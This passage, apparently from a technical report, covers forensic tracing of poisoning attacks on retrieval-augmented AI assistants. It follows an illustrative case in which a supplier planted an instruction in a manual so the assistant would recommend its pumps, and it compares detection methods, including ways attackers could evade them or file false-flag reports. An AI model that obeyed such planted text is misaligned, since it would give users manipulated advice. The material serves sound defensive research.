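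Storing identifiers avoids that copy, but an identifier is useful only while the operator has the text it refers to. If the software overwrites version 3 when the supplier uploads version 4, the investigators will know that chunk 31 was in the prompt but not what it contained. The operator can keep old versions in an archive with the same access rules as the originals. Even then, the log contains the sensitive questions and answers.

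In their joint guidance, NSA and its partners recommend a database that never erases anything, but acknowledge that operators may need to delete old material. An operator could meet both needs by keeping only identifiers, hashes and signatures in the permanent record and storing the erasable text separately. After erasing a personnel file, the operator could still show that the file had existed and which answers had used it.

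The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to set retention periods when they design the system, and to protect privacy in prompt logs. The right period depends on how long an attack might go unnoticed. In the pump incident, the complaint came after 21 days. If the 36 answers were spread evenly over that time, a log kept for 14 days would have lost about 12 of them, and the people who received those answers might never hear that the advice was bad. Keeping identifiers for a year but full questions and answers for only a month or two would limit the privacy risk, though once the text was deleted, the team could identify the affected answers but not read them.

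The evidence also needs careful handling because a log of full prompts contains the planted instruction. Asking a language model to summarise 586 answers and their sources may expose it to the attack. The framework warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic work, and suggests running them in an isolated environment. Having already identified chunk 31, the team could also remove it from the material it gives the tool.

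## How to find the harmful text when the records are not enough

In the pump incident, the investigators found the planted instruction by reading the four chunks in the retrieval log. The cause of a bad recommendation is harder to find when the prompt contained ten chunks from ten documents, none with an obvious instruction to the model. The log shows that all ten were in the prompt but not which of them caused the recommendation. If the cause is a false statement that reads like the true ones, reading the chunks may not identify it either.

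Causal tracing can narrow the list of suspect texts. Some methods change what the model reads and check whether the answer changes, while others measure the influence of each piece of text inside the model.

### Removing one chunk at a time

The simplest causal test is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one chunk from the prompt, asks the same question again, puts the chunk back and moves on to the next. A finer version measures how probable the original answer is under each prompt. The score for chunk *i* is

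score(*i*) = P(answer | all chunks) − P(answer | all chunks except *i*).

A large drop suggests that the answer depended on that chunk. Ten chunks need only eleven runs, including one with the full prompt.

The test fails when two chunks can each produce the answer alone. Suppose the supplier planted its recommendation in both the manual and a maintenance bulletin, and the search returned both. The figures below are invented.

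| Chunks in the prompt | Chance that the assistant recommends the supplier |
|---|---|
| All ten | 95% |
| All except the manual's | 95% |
| All except the bulletin's | 95% |
| All except both | 5% |

If either planted chunk is removed, the other still produces the same answer, so both score zero, as do the eight harmless chunks. A harmless text can also hide a malicious one in this way. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text contains an instruction to answer "April 22, 2025" and a harmless text gives the same date for the release of a television series. Removing the instruction barely changes the answer.

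Attackers often plant several texts for one question, as PoisonedRAG does, so this weakness is serious in practice.

The opposite test gives the model one chunk at a time. It would catch both planted chunks here, but it fails when an answer depends on two chunks together. For example, if one chunk states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

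Shapley values handle both cases. They average the difference a chunk makes when added to each possible combination of the others. In the pump example, adding the manual's chunk raises the chance of the recommendation by 90 points if the bulletin's chunk is absent and by nothing if it is present. Each planted chunk scores 45 points when averaged over all the orders in which the chunks could be added, and the other eight score zero. The number of combinations grows from 1,024 for ten chunks to more than a million for twenty, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample.

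With only ten suspects, an investigator could instead remove each chunk and each pair of chunks in turn. That takes 56 runs, or 280 with five repeats of each to allow for variation in the model's answers. At two seconds a run, even 280 runs take less than ten minutes. This would identify the manual and the bulletin, but not three chunks that could each produce the answer alone.

### RAGForensics

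RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, avoids these combinations by judging each text separately. It works in four steps:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. The software searches the database with that question and takes the top five texts.
3. A language model receives the question, the reported answer and one text at a time. It judges whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct, and labels the text yes or no.
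4. The software removes the texts labelled yes and searches again. It stops when the top five are all texts that the model has labelled no.

The repeated search matters because removing five planted texts may bring five more into the top results.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that replaced the false statements with instructions. By default, they planted five texts per question. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

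Even a low error rate matters when most of the logged chunks are harmless. If one of ten chunks is harmful and the judge has a 2.7% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other nine, the chance that at least one harmless chunk is flagged is about 22%, assuming independent errors.

The researchers also asked the answering model to explain which texts it had used. Its explanations missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts, which is further evidence against relying on citations.

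Two attempts to fool the judge had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 96% in both. In one, the planted text included a claim that it would lead to the correct answer. In the other, it included the correct answer alongside the false one.

Removing the flagged texts cut attack success from 100% to zero on two datasets and to between 6% and 12% on HotpotQA. However, the system then answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset and attack. To raise this to at least 96%, Zhang and colleagues added a correct text for each reported question, marked it as the latest information, and told the model to prefer marked text. But an attacker who learned the mark could put it in a planted document.

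A yes from the judge means that a text supports the reported answer, not that the text is false or malicious. An honest test report with favourable results for the supplier's pumps could get the same label as the planted instruction.

### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system from much of the same team. It also starts from a reported question and answer, but it relies on scores instead of one model's judgement.

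RAGOrigin first determines how far down the search results to look. It ranks the texts in the database by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into blocks of five, and gives the model the question with one block at a time. A second model checks whether each reply matches the reported answer. The process stops once half of the tested blocks have failed to reproduce that answer, and all the texts tested so far become suspects. There are ten suspects if the first block reproduces the answer and the second does not, or twenty if the first two reproduce it and the next two do not.

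Each suspect then gets three scores:

- Embedding similarity is how close the text's vector is to the question's.
- Semantic correlation is how well a small open model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- Generation influence is how probable the reported answer is when the small model has only this text and the question.

For a reported answer of *n* tokens, the third score is the average log probability

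(1/*n*) Σ log P(token *j* | text, question, earlier answer tokens).

The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its average across the suspects and dividing by its standard deviation. It then averages the three results to get each suspect's responsibility score. K-means clustering, a method that sorts numbers into groups around their averages, splits the suspects into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin flags the higher-scoring group.

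The first step is important because accuracy on Natural Questions fell to about half for several attacks, and to 20% for one, when the researchers considered only the top five texts. This was probably because all five texts were often planted. With no harmless texts for comparison, the clustering split the planted ones into two groups and labelled one group harmless.

The main tests covered nine attacks on five datasets, with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. RAGForensics did almost as well against attacks designed to produce a particular false answer, but not against four that made the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it missed 54% to 87% of the texts planted in those four attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the planted texts that misled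 the judge.

They also tested attackers who knew how RAGOrigin worked. These attackers extended the planted text with an honest passage, a planted text meant for another question, or a string of characters that their software had chosen to lower two of the three scores. Accuracy on Natural Questions remained at least 97%. Against an attack that worked only when two planted texts were in the same prompt, accuracy was at least 96% on all five datasets.

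That last result is surprising, since the generation score is computed from one text at a time. The explanation may be that the researchers began both texts with the target question, which would have kept the other two scores high even if neither text could produce the false answer alone.

The supplier manual would be a harder test for the same reason. Its planted instruction does not resemble any question, and the search returns chunk 31 because of the legitimate text around it. Two of the chunk's three scores might therefore be no higher than those of harmless chunks about pumps. The generation score might still reveal the chunk, but averaging it with the other two would weaken the signal.

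RAGOrigin also flags something even when nobody has planted anything, because its clustering always produces a higher group. Zhang and colleagues suggest first asking the model the same question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without an attack, but it cannot recognise an honest mistake in a document. If an outdated price list caused the bad recommendation, the model would probably answer differently without it, and the case would still look like an attack.

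### Measuring influence in long prompts and inside the model

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin were designed for databases with many short texts. TracLLM handles a single long prompt, which might contain 200 passages, and reduces the number of tests by scoring passages in groups. To find the five most influential passages, it divides the 200 into ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the most influence on the answer, and halves each of them. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

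TracLLM can score a group of texts using Shapley values, leave-one-out or other methods. It averages only the largest differences a text makes, because most combinations of texts reveal little about that text's influence. Wang and colleagues report that it found 89% of the texts that PoisonedRAG planted in Natural Questions.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from a related team, tries to make this faster by using attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much it draws on each token when it processes another. It averages the weights of only the most influential tokens in each text, because an average over every token would dilute the weight of a short instruction. The model can also divide its attention between two texts that support the same answer. To reduce this problem, AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random subsets of the texts, which often contain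 only one of the two.

On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts that AttnTrace identified were malicious, and it found 95% of all malicious texts. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took more than 100.

Wang and colleagues also used AttnTrace with DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, the two detectors that had flagged every long text in the PISanitizer tests. AttnTrace first picks out the most influential passages, so the detectors have less text to check, which improved their accuracy.

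Only someone who can run a model can see its attention weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the researchers propose running the trace on an open one, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The result shows what influenced the open model, which may not be what influenced the original. An investigator can check by removing the suspect text and asking the original model the same question again.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which runs after the search and before the model answers, without waiting for a complaint. For each retrieved document, TRACE calculates which tokens most affect the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential word or phrase appears in several documents, TRACE repeats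 the calculation with that word or phrase as the target and raises an alert if influential tokens again recur.

With its balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. If an attacker targeted one of the 1,000 questions that the manufacturer's assistant answers each day, TRACE would probably catch the attack but would also raise about 131 false alarms that day. On 17 sets of honest documents that agreed with one another, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first check before further investigation.

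TRACE also flags the retrieved documents as a set, without identifying which ones are harmful. It depends on several documents promoting the same answer, so the researchers exclude attacks that use a single document. TRACE would probably miss the instruction in the supplier manual.

### What records and tracing can each establish

The two approaches answer different questions, and an investigator will often need both.

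| | Provenance records and retrieval log | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the incident | A record for every chunk and a log entry for every answer | Nothing, if the harmful text is still in the database |
| Needed for the investigation | The answer's log entry | The question, the wrong answer, and a model to run the tests |
| Computing time for one answer | Under a millisecond for a lookup | About 2 seconds with RAGOrigin, 10 with AttnTrace, over 100 with TracLLM |
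| What it can establish | Which chunks were in the prompt, and which account submitted each document | Which text probably produced the answer |
| What it leaves open | Which of those chunks caused the answer | Who submitted the text, and which other answers it affected |

Fees for tracing are negligible. Zhang and colleagues report that RAGOrigin's are at most $0.0004 per wrong answer, although they measured its two-second running time on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. An operator who keeps records pays for signing and storage even if no attack happens.

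Staff time would cost more than running either method. Running RAGOrigin on all 586 answers from the pump incident would take about 20 minutes and cost at most 23 cents. But RAGOrigin assumes that every answer it is given is wrong, so a person would have to find the 14 bad recommendations first.

Tracing becomes less reliable as time passes. RAGOrigin was still at least 98% accurate when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, but no method can find a text that has been deleted. If the supplier replaced version 3 of its manual before the buyer complained, a new search would return the clean version. With a retrieval log and an archive of old versions, the team could rebuild the original prompt and run the trace on that. If the model's provider has also withdrawn the version that wrote the answer, the team would have to use another.

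Neither method proves intent. Even if the supplier uploaded the text and it caused the recommendation, it might have been an honest sales claim that the model gave too much weight.

An attacker can also use tracing to get legitimate documents removed. In a false-flag attack, someone reports a correct answer as wrong, and the software identifies the documents that support that answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude dishonest reports from their tests and recommend that a person check each case. Even temporarily blocking a flagged document could hide good information from users.

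### Chunk length and the precision of the result

If tracing identifies a 4,000-token chunk as the cause, someone still has to find the harmful sentence in it, which takes up to 13 minutes at the reading speed assumed earlier. Deleting the whole chunk instead would remove a third of the supplier manual to get rid of 40 tokens.

Investigators can narrow the search without storing shorter chunks. TracLLM works on passages, paragraphs or single sentences, so they could divide the suspect chunk into 16 pieces of 250 tokens and test each one. Or they could halve the chunk repeatedly, each time keeping the half that still produces the bad answer, which leaves 250 tokens after four rounds. Halving fails if the instruction needs text from both halves to work. Cutting at sentence boundaries makes the test less likely to split the instruction.

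Tracing whole chunks first and then dividing only the most likely sources avoids most of the work of testing very small pieces from the start. Splitting ten chunks of 4,000 tokens into pieces of 250 would produce 160 pieces, which means more tests and more chances for random variation to make a harmless piece look harmful.

Long chunks may also make the first stage less accurate, because the judge in RAGForensics, like a screener, would have to detect a 40-token instruction among thousands of harmless tokens. The published tests of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin varied the number of retrieved texts, the number of planted texts and the models, but did not compare chunk lengths. A direct test could use the three chunk lengths proposed earlier for screeners, and measure how often tracing found the right chunk and how much text a person then had to read to find the instruction.
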